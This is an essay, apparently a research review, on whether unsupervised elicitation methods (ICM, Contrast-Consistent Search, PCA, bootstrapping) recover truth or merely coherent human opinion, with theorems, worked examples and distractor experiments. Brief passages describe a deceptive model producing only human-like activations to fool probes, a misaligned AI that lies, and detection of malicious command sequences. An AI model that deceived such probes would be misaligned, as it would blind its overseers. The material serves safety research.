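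According to *More Accurate, Less Human*, error consistency between a model and a panel of people is a rescaled measure of how far the model succeeds on the questions that people find easy. People also differ a lot from each other. Among the ten observers in that study, error consistency between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with an average of 0.49, so a model's score means little without knowing how consistent people are with one another.

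Comparing the ICM-trained model with a copy of the same base model trained on gold labels could control for difficulty. Both would face the same hard questions, so difficulty should raise their overlap with human errors by about the same amount. If the ICM-trained model shared many more errors with people, the extra would more likely come from human opinion in the labels than from difficulty. This comparison wouldn't catch every human error, because a few thousand gold labels may leave many of the base model's misconceptions in place.

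Clearer questions might also help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of coding rules increased agreement among people and between people and models. The researchers conclude that much of the shared disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and rules.

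That finding suggests a way to distinguish two causes of shared errors. If a model and a person both err because a question is unclear, rewriting it should remove many of the shared errors. If they err because both have learned the same false belief, a clearer question will get the same wrong answer more reliably. Nakamura and colleagues also warn against assuming that a human label is right whenever a model disagrees with it. The model or the person may be wrong, or the rule may allow both answers.

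The test can reveal differences that accuracy can't. When Geirhos and colleagues applied it to images, consistency between the networks and people was close to zero in two experiments, one with line drawings and one with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were, even though people were more accurate.

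Language models may be closer to people than those image networks were, since they learn from what people write. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models 3,202 multiple-choice exam questions that students had answered. When the models were shown all the options and chose a letter, 49% to 59% of their errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time.

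The largest Qwen model gave 435 wrong answers and was right about 86% of the time, compared with an average of 60.5% for the students. When it was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer 59% of the time. The smallest Qwen model made four times as many errors and chose the most popular wrong answer in 52% of them. So the more accurate model's errors looked no less human.

This doesn't settle the question either. A popular wrong answer may be popular because it is nearly right, so a student and a model could arrive at it independently. The effect was also weaker, at 39% to 44%, when the models scored each answer without seeing the others, which is closer to how ICM's claims work. And Liu and colleagues didn't train any of their models with ICM, so their results don't show whether a search for coherent labels would remove human mistakes or make them more uniform. They do show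 that a model can beat people by 25 points and still make the mistakes people make.

### The best case for the argument

A narrower version of the argument holds. Nobody trained these models to copy particular annotators, so the results are good evidence that a model can perform well without an annotator's labels and can avoid errors peculiar to a group of annotators. The gender task is also evidence that, on a question of fact, a model can outperform the people it might have been simulating. If developers mainly worry that hired raters are careless or inexpert, this is most of the evidence they need.

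A defender might also point to the Llama chat models, which Meta trained heavily on human feedback. Wen and colleagues report that the Llama 2 series used nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments. If the benchmarks rewarded only simulating human opinion, one might expect such models to win, but ICM beat them by a wide margin. Similarly, GPT-4o's labels were only about as useful as human labels on Alpaca, which Wen and colleagues take as a possible sign that human training data limits how well chatbots judge helpfulness.

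The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The chat models answered zero-shot, which can understate a model's ability, as it did for the base models in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests. The GPT-4o result is also an odd basis for a claim about truth, because the correct labels on Alpaca are themselves decided by human vote. If human training data limit GPT-4o there, it must be because the data are noisy or come from an unrepresentative group, so escaping that limit would bring a model closer to typical human opinion.

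A better reply for the defender is that "simulating human text" is too flexible. Whenever a model gives a right answer, a sceptic can say that the answer was in its training data or followed from patterns there. Almost any success would then count as simulation, and no experiment could count against it. This complaint is fair, because a language model's knowledge has to come from somewhere, and learning a fact from text doesn't make the model a human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' sense.

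The sceptic can answer the complaint by making a more specific claim in advance. The claim that a model repeats the typical human verdict can be tested on questions where that verdict is false and there is independent evidence that the model has the information to do better. On those questions, a simulator would give the popular answer and a truth-tracking model would give the correct one.

When someone asked under Wen and colleagues' forum post whether the work was an attempt to elicit latent knowledge, one participant replied that it was at least related, since it aims to bring out a model's "true belief" where no correct labels exist, perhaps along with some additional learning. The participant added that how far it solves the problem in practice depends on whether it still works when an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. None of the four benchmarks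 was built to create that conflict. TruthfulQA comes closest, but its true answers are also ones that informed people give.

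## Why would a coherent set of labels be a true one?

The benchmark results can't settle whether ICM finds the truth, so the claim that it does has to rest partly on theory. The theory is that true statements fit together in a way that few other sets of statements do, so a search for labels that fit together should end at the true ones. Collin Burns made this argument in 2022, before he co-authored the ICM paper, but he also gave several reasons to doubt that coherence alone would be enough.

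### Why truth might stand out

In a post on how his research on finding knowledge inside language models could help with AI alignment, Burns (2022) argued that working out whether a text is true helps a language model predict what comes next, just as working out whether a film review is positive does. If the sentences so far are true, the next one probably is too. Burns therefore expected capable models to represent truth internally.

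As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that a meaningful property, such as positive sentiment, often corresponds to a direction in that space. If truth also corresponds to a direction, we might be able to find that direction.

A model represents many properties, so the search needs a way to pick out truth. Burns suggested using logic, because if a statement is true, its negation is false, and most other properties don't behave like this. For example, a statement about Paris and its negation are both about Paris.

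Burns also expected few other features in a model to resemble truth. On a typical question, it might help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think it true, but probably not whether Bill Gates in particular would. If so, a developer could list all the truth-like features and would need very little extra information to choose the right one. Burns guessed one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, wouldn't be very different.

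This matters for AI safety because logic applies both to questions that people can judge and to questions that they can't. A method that relies on human labels may break down at the limit of human judgment, but that limit isn't built into a method that uses none. Such a method's success on questions people can check is therefore some evidence of how well it will do on the others.

The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the world is coherent but the text that language models learn from generally isn't. Requiring coherence might therefore filter out some of the false opinions in the text. The paper itself is more sceptical, arguing that people should be logically coherent because they aim to represent a coherent world, and that it is unclear why the same norm should apply to a language model.

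### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) turned this idea into a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS makes two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", then runs the model on both and records the activations.

The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. CCS is meant to detect the difference in truth. To try to remove the difference due to the last word, it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

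CCS then trains a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that the text is true. Write $p^+$ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for its output on the "No" text. The probe has to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

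The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The second term wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could minimise it by outputting 0 for everything.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
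|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so CCS can sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues labeled the groups whichever way gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so CCS could never score below 50%. They suggest that logic could also identify the true group. If two statements fall into different groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group CCS puts that claim in is the false one.

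They tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting adjusted to give equal numbers of each answer. (They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the datasets.) A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the probe.

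When prompts began with a series of wrong answers, the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS was still 83.8%. This means the activations can contain the right answer even when the output is wrong. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

The logic in the loss may not be why CCS worked. Scott Emmons pointed out that, in the same experiments, a method that finds the main way in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) largely agree with him in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Much of the success seems to come from building pairs of opposite texts, since a standard method can then find whatever most distinguishes them.

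### What a person would say

Burns guessed that current models have only a feature for, roughly, "what a human would say is true", and that much stronger models might also have one for what the model itself takes to be true. He did not claim that CCS had found what models believe, and he said the CCS paper did not show that the method could tell these two features apart.

Burns was also wary of using a model's outputs. A base model can answer without any labels collected for the task, but he described its answers as essentially predictions of what people would say, so CCS reads activations instead. ICM depends entirely on outputs, because its score is made up of the probabilities a base model gives to "True" and "False". By the standard Burns used in 2022, ICM would be unsupervised only in a weak sense.

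Part of his argument does support using outputs. He predicted that if a prompt contained correct answers to questions too hard for any person, a good enough text predictor would answer similar questions correctly, as long as it had the knowledge. ICM's prompts contain many labelled examples, so if those labels are accurate, the base model might also label new examples accurately. But ICM has to find the accurate labels first, using the same model's predictions.

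A commenter in the forum discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' work went further, arguing that a base model contains only simulations of people because it is trained to predict what people wrote. In this view, the closest thing to hidden knowledge is an average of human opinion before the model adjusts it for a particular kind of writer, which is very similar to the typical human verdict.

### Questions on which people have no opinion

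Burns proposes a way to separate human opinion from the model's own view. The developer first searches for every feature that obeys the rules of logic, for example by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be unrelated to the ones already found. The developer then tests these features on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for "what a human would say" should be close to 50/50 on these questions, because a person wouldn't know the answer, but a feature for what the model believes should be confident. Burns credits this idea to Beth Barnes.

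For example, the question might be whether an untested drug will bind to a certain protein. If one candidate feature stays near 0.5 on hundreds of such questions and another is nearly always close to 0 or 1, the second is more likely to be the model's own view.

A commenter on Burns's post objected that a simulated human might be confident and wrong. This is most likely when people think they have all the relevant information but are being deceived, or when they overlook a subtle fact that the model has picked up. The vault is an example, since anyone who sees the diamond on the screen will be sure it is there.

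Burns replied that the developer chooses the test questions and can pick ones on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might "just work". It seems to answer the objection as long as the feature identified on the open questions means the same thing on questions where people are deceived. The commenter's other worry is harder to answer. A deceptive model might learn to produce only the activations that go with human beliefs whenever it is in use.

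Burns also considered a third candidate, a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system would be lying wherever its answers differed from the true ones. He suggested that a model simulating it would have to keep track of its lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the lying system's perspective. He presented this argument as a rough sketch, and it assumes that the system lies deliberately.

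### Is truth simple enough to find?

Another commenter, who was also working on eliciting latent knowledge, doubted that the main issue was whether a method uses labels. They thought label-free methods mostly work when a model represents truth simply enough, and that methods with labels need much the same assumption. If truth is a single direction in the activations, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating, and either kind of method should find it. Success depends mainly on whether "report the truth" is simpler for a probe to learn than "give the answer that minimises the loss".

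Burns and the commenter both thought truth would probably be simple to read from a model. The commenter put the chance at better than even, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. Burns put it at about 75–80%, mostly because he thought developers might easily modify a model to make truth simple to read, for instance with the right prompt. He expected models to represent truth much as current models represent sentiment. The commenter found it less clear why a model that understood things no human does would represent plain-language claims about them in a simple way.

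They also disagreed about how to interpret CCS's results. The commenter was not surprised that a model's activations contain a feature very similar to what the model is about to output, and so thought that matching zero-shot prompting was little evidence that CCS had found anything deeper. Burns had expected to need labels to find such a feature.

Trying these methods on a model that never learned from human sentences, such as one that plays the board game Go, would avoid part of the problem. If a label-free method could recover what such a model represents about a position, imitation of human text could not explain the result.

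A reviewer later wrote under the same article that CCS in its original form doesn't seem especially promising for eliciting knowledge, but praised Burns for trying a simple idea that others had expected to fail.

### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

In their first theorem, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of a question, however irrelevant, can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour truth over other features, as it would have to for the argument from logic to work.

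The proof takes only a few lines. Let $h(q)$ be any function that gives each question either 0 or 1. Define a probe that outputs $p^+ = h(q)$ on the "Yes" text and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$ on the "No" text. The two terms of the loss are then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. CCS takes its final answer from the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which here is $(h + h)/2 = h$, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the irrelevant property is present.

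Suppose $h$ is 1 when a question contains a digit and 0 otherwise. For three easy questions, a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks digits would give:

| Question | Truth probe ($p^+$, $p^-$) | Digit probe ($p^+$, $p^-$) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have a loss of zero, but the digit probe gets two of the three answers wrong. It still has zero loss because the loss only compares the two texts within each pair, not the answers to different questions.

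The second theorem covers probes that give probabilities other than 0 and 1. For any trained probe and any other way of answering the questions, there is a probe that gives those other answers and has exactly the same loss. It keeps the trained probe's probabilities where the two sets of answers agree, and replaces $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$ where they disagree. The theorem uses a corrected version of the loss, since the original is biased towards low probabilities. Under the original loss, a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05, and the reversed probe, which outputs 0.1 and 0.8, scores 0.02, which is better.

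These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A simple probe can only track digits if the model's activations encode the right combination of "contains a digit" and "ends in Yes". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that what CCS finds depends on things like the prompt, the training procedure and the model. CCS may find the truth, but its loss gives no reason to expect that it will. In the researchers' experiments, probes learned features that had been planted, so the problem also occurs in practice.

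A natural response is to require consistency across more logically related claims. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss from a statement and its negation to many related events, each described in several ways. The digit probe would fail this test, because it would answer "No" to "Do cats have four legs?" and "Yes" to "Do cats have 4 legs?". Most irrelevant features would probably fail too. A false belief could still pass if someone had worked out its implications, since false claims can be consistent with each other.

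### What mutual predictability adds

ICM's consistency rule has the same weakness. With 100 pairs of opposite claims, $2^{100}$ labellings, or about $10^{30}$, mark exactly one claim in each pair true. But Wen and colleagues use the rule only to block trivial labellings and rely on mutual predictability to choose among the others.

This narrows the choice of labels. If labels depended on whether a claim contained a digit, a base model would have little reason to expect that pattern in labels presented as "true" or "false", and it might predict each one with a probability of about 0.5. True labels, each predicted at 0.9, would then score much higher, as the correct labels did against the reversed ones in the harmlessness example.

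Mutual predictability is less useful against false beliefs that many people share. Imagine a base model trained only on text from around 1880, when most physicists believed in the aether, and four claims for it to label:

1. Light travels through a medium that fills all of space.
2. Light can cross space that contains no medium.
3. The Earth moves through this medium as it orbits the sun.
4. The Earth moves through space that contains no such medium.

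A believer in the aether would label these claims true, false, true, false. The correct labels are the reverse. Both sets are consistent, since each marks one claim true in each pair of opposites. Nearly every text that affirms one part of the aether theory affirms the rest, so suppose the model assigns each of the believer's labels a probability of 0.95, given the other three. Suppose it assigns each correct label a slightly lower probability, 0.9, given the other three correct labels.

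| Labelling | Probability of each label | $50 \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D)$ | Contradictions | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aether exists | 0.95 | 50 · 4 · ln 0.95 = −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Aether doesn't exist | 0.90 | 50 · 4 · ln 0.90 = −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |

The false labels score higher than the true ones. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies both scores equally. Each additional claim of this kind adds about 2.7 points to the lead, so more of them make the problem worse. A better search would find the false labels more reliably, because they have the highest score.

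These probabilities are invented, and a current model would probably reject the aether because its training text includes the physics that refuted the theory. The example applies to errors that the training text doesn't yet correct.

Mutual predictability can also favour truth. On a question where people have no settled opinion, labels based on human opinion would be hard to predict, with a probability of about 0.5 each. If the model had the relevant knowledge, the true labels would be easier to predict from one another and should score higher. So the score should favour truth over human opinion on the open questions that Burns wanted to use as a test, but favour human opinion on the questions his commenter raised, where people are confident and wrong.

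Qiu and colleagues put the dependence on the training text in general terms. They show that looking for coherent answers amounts to preferring answers with a short description, measured by how probable a starting model, or prior, finds the whole set. If the prior gives a set of answers $\pi$ a probability of 1/4, describing it takes two bits, and if the probability is 1/1,024, it takes ten. Their theory is about learning from $N$ correct labels together with many unlabelled questions. The learner should pick the set with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions, after subtracting the penalty

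$$\text{reg}(\pi) = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the prior probability and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. They prove that the best prior, judged by a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, is the one closest to the process that produces the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice.

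Suppose the prior gives the popular answers a probability of 1/4 and the true answers 1/1,024. With 100 correct labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalties are 0.22 and 0.36, so the true answers score better only if the popular ones get more than about 14% of the labelled questions wrong. With 1,000 labels, that threshold falls to about 4%. Correct labels can therefore outweigh the prior's preference for a popular error, but only if someone knows the answers to the labelled questions.

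ICM has no labels, so it has only the prior to rely on. For that case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture when coherence alone would be enough, but they don't prove it. In preliminary experiments, they found that measures of coherence indicated truthfulness better than asking a language model to judge the answers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't address questions on which the pretrained model reproduces a popular mistake.

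### Coherent answers for Democrats and Republicans

*Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (Pei, 2026), a George Washington University thesis, applies ICM to group opinions, where the target isn't truth. Like Mahbub and colleagues, Pei used ICM to produce examples of a chosen group's answers. With these examples, the model again predicted Americans' survey responses slightly better than it did with real answers. When predicting which chatbot responses different kinds of user prefer, it was right 77.37% of the time with ICM's examples and 77.97% with real ones.

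The same algorithm thus produced one set of answers for Democrats and another for Republicans. If the two parties disagree about a matter of fact, at least one of these sets contains a false answer, and checking for coherence did not detect it. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's examples significantly improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents. This may be because independents' views are less closely related, so one answer is less useful for predicting another.

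Mahbub and colleagues also measured logical stability, which is how often a model accepts exactly one of two opposite survey answers when asked about each separately. Models that had seen ICM's examples did this more often than models that had seen the real survey answers. On the international questions, the model with no examples was very stable but not very accurate, so consistent answers can easily be wrong.

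When they supplied four real survey answers for each of the three countries where ICM had done worst, the final labels became less coherent but more accurate. They also compared three ways of choosing which questions to ask people. The table gives the final labels' coherence score and the share that matched the survey.

| How they chose the four questions | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
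| ICM's least confident labels | 125.1 (90%) | 150.0 (75%) | 142.0 (92%) |
| Active learning | 111.5 (83%) | 148.6 (72%) | 107.9 (61%) |
| At random | 101.9 (77%) | 138.2 (81%) | 99.2 (79%) |

In Britain, the more coherent labels were always more accurate. In Indonesia, the least coherent set was the most accurate, and in Nigeria, the set with middling coherence was the least accurate by far. This is limited evidence, from one random seed and three countries, but it suggests that a developer who picks the most coherent labels will often choose well and sometimes badly.

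Mahbub and colleagues connect their approach to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should revise their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two agree. This has some appeal for values, since consistency may be part of what makes a set of values reasonable. It is harder to defend for facts, because someone's beliefs about the aether can all agree with one another even though the aether doesn't exist.

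Qiu and colleagues note a related dispute among philosophers about whether beliefs may support each other, which some think is circular. ICM relies on this kind of mutual support, because it treats each label as evidence for the others.

### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have also asked when agreement makes a set of claims more likely to be true, often using the example of witnesses in court. Results from probability theory in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) imply that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, even if everything else about them is equal. Agreement can still be strong evidence, but only if the witnesses are independent of one another and each is at least slightly credible.

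Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and several witnesses say that it is true. If each is right with probability $r$, and their mistakes are unrelated, then after $n$ of them agree, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^n$$

| Witnesses | After one says the claim is true | After three say so |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 80% | 98.5% |
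| Right 80% of the time, but two copy the first | 80% | 80% |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 23% |

Agreement among witnesses adds no evidence for a claim if they are copies of one another or are guessing. If each witness is more often wrong than right, as people are about a popular misconception, the claim becomes less likely to be true as more of them agree on it.

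ICM's labels aren't independent evidence, because one model produces all of them and has the others in its prompt when it assigns each one. Any independence must come from the people who wrote the training text. There is probably a lot of it in school arithmetic, because people make different mistakes and only the right answer keeps coming up. The same may hold for guessing an author's gender, because people who mention their own gender know the answer and aren't copying it from anyone else.

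Beliefs about the aether, by contrast, were not independent, because physicists learned the theory from the same teachers and textbooks. A thousand papers that assumed it therefore provided far less evidence than a thousand separate observations would have. A base model trained on those papers would predict the theory very easily, and ICM's score would not reflect how few independent sources supported it.

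## What errors appear when truth is not the most prominent pattern in the data?

On most of the benchmarks where ICM did well, the property researchers wanted to label was probably also the easiest for the model to detect. Arithmetic solutions, for example, differ most clearly in whether they are correct. Real data may contain other patterns, such as which political side a statement favours, and a search for coherent labels could find one of those instead. Researchers have tested for this by giving models data that contain both truth and a competing pattern, then checking which one the labels follow.

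### What Alice thinks

Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the irrelevant features that their theorems allow would appear in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. They then applied three label-free methods to the model's activations: CCS; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most; and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

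All three methods separated positive reviews from negative ones well without the random words, but did no better than guessing with them. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on the random numbers each probe started from.

The next experiment used a more natural distraction than ending reviews in "Banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each review came with a randomly chosen opinion from her, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and no longer predicted whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

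In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the passage whose topic the model had to identify. Earlier examples in the prompt explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

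A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. The label-free methods had no information about which pattern people wanted.

Even sensible changes to the prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. A developer without reference answers wouldn't know which prompt to choose.

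Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the two sentiment words in the prompt ("positive" or "negative") matched, rather than representing Alice's beliefs. This explanation fits the experiment about companies less well, because the prompt contained no opinion on the new passage to compare with.

These results matter for Collin Burns's proposal to list all the truth-like features in a model and pick out the right one. Burns expected only a few such features. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could be fairly consistent. They therefore expect better methods to avoid distractions like "Banana" but still to confuse a simulated person's beliefs with the model's own knowledge.

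### What a professor said

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) extended these tests to prompting methods and more realistic data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise the work in a blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

The experiment compared two ways of training a model for tasks that people can't label. Label-free methods use only the hard questions. Easy-to-hard methods learn from correct labels on a much easier task, here deciding which of two numbers is larger. The label-free methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, the lower-compute self-labelling method that had nearly matched gold labels on the older benchmarks.

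The first test used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge which was better. The researchers then added the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the final answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the professor was right about half the time.

| Pattern added to the data | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
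|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. To get a sense of how large the effect is, suppose a method is right 85% of the time without the professor. With the professor, it follows the professor's answer on a share $s$ of the problems and does as well as before on the rest. Its accuracy is then

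$$0.5s + 0.85(1-s) = 0.85 - 0.35s$$

A fall of 10 points means $s$ is about 0.29, so the method would be copying the professor on more than a quarter of the problems.

A professor's answer to a school maths problem is usually good evidence, so a small model with low confidence in its own arithmetic might do well to use it. The model could learn that this professor was unreliable only by comparing his answers with correct ones, which a label-free method doesn't have.

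That defence is weaker for the next dataset, LIAR, which contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly classified statements by political leaning. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

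The researchers found a similar result in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the task was to label comments as sexually explicit or not, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

Wen and colleagues' poem test showed that ICM can't find a preference that the prompt doesn't mention. On LIAR, the prompt described exactly what the researchers wanted, and the methods still found something else. Naming the concept therefore helps only if no other pattern in the data is much more prominent to the model.

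ICM's consistency rule wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the professor backs the first of two solutions. Marking "the first is better" true and "the second is better" false satisfies the rule whether or not the professor is right. Labels that always follow the professor would also be easy to predict, since each example gives more evidence about what the labels mean.

### When nearly all the examples are the same

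Benchmarks usually contain about as many true claims as false ones. But someone looking for rare failures, such as malicious code among thousands of harmless programs, will have very few examples of them. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalanced training sets.

There is good reason to expect CCS and PCA to fail, because both first subtract the average "Yes" and "No" activations. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood.

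In the GSM8K experiment, however, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as expected. The asymmetry may arise because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which could give the probes a difference to learn from.

The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, was closer to a real safety problem. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, and the model had to judge whether they were suspicious. The malicious sequences ended by downloading and running dummy malware. Even when half the training examples were safe, the label-free methods did poorly, which the researchers attribute partly to salient features such as text length. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method achieved an AUROC above 0.75.

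The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use this training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 0.87, even though its training labels were only about the sizes of numbers. With the eight-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.67, which was worse than CCS on balanced data.

The scores could even be slightly too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore get some examples right by recognising the weaker model's style.

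### Questions with no factual answer

A useful method's scores should also reflect uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would get very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political opinions scores in between.

They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let $G$ be the truth scores for the maths solutions, $P$ the scores for the political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages. Then

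$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Variance measures how widely the scores spread out. A method that is sure about the maths and unsure about politics spreads the maths scores widely and keeps the political ones close together in the middle. Some made-up scores show what the measure picks up, where a positive score means "true":

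| What the method does | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only the maths | Half +2, half −2 | All 0 | 100% |
| Treats politics like maths | Half +2, half −2 | Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| Mainly separates the two subjects | Half +2, half −2 | All +10 | 7% |

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Most of the very low scores came from methods that had learned to tell the two subjects apart. Other methods treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

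The bootstrapping result shows how labels can be coherent but wrong. "Liberal answers are true" is a simple rule, and once a few labels follow it, the model can easily predict the rest. The opposite rule would be just as simple. The model presumably ended up with the liberal one because of associations in its training text, but the labels look just like judgments of fact.

### Combining methods

The researchers hoped that two changes would help. The first was to combine label-free and easy-to-hard training, so that the easy labels would rule out patterns unrelated to truth. In one version, they trained a probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones.

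The second approach was to combine 128 or 256 probes, on the theory that at least one of them might track the truth. One method gave each probe a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the group so far. The other gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task counted about 55 times as much as one with 0.5.

Two methods for avoiding these errors didn't work reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political pattern in LIAR but not the toxicity pattern in Civil Comments. Another group tried to remove distracting features by clustering similar activations and subtracting each cluster's average, but this didn't noticeably improve accuracy in the professor test.

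Voting among probes helps when their errors differ. If political leaning is the most prominent pattern in the activations, many probes will pick it up, and voting will reinforce it.

### How far the results apply to ICM

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM because it takes less compute. ICM searches harder than bootstrapping does for labels that predict one another, which could help or hurt. A larger set of examples might reveal that some labels don't fit, but it would probably make a pattern like political leaning fit better.

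The experiments also did not include any method that fine-tunes the whole model. The main tests of distracting features used only the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with eight billion parameters, and all the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Current models are far more capable and might know the facts in LIAR much better. That could make accuracy more salient, but a stronger model would probably also be better at recognising political leaning.

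The researchers acknowledge that some of the data were artificial. Few people would mix school maths with political opinions, and the two subjects differ so much that some methods learned only to tell them apart. The results show that these failures can happen on fairly ordinary data, but not how often they would happen with ICM and a frontier model.

### Errors that training could inherit

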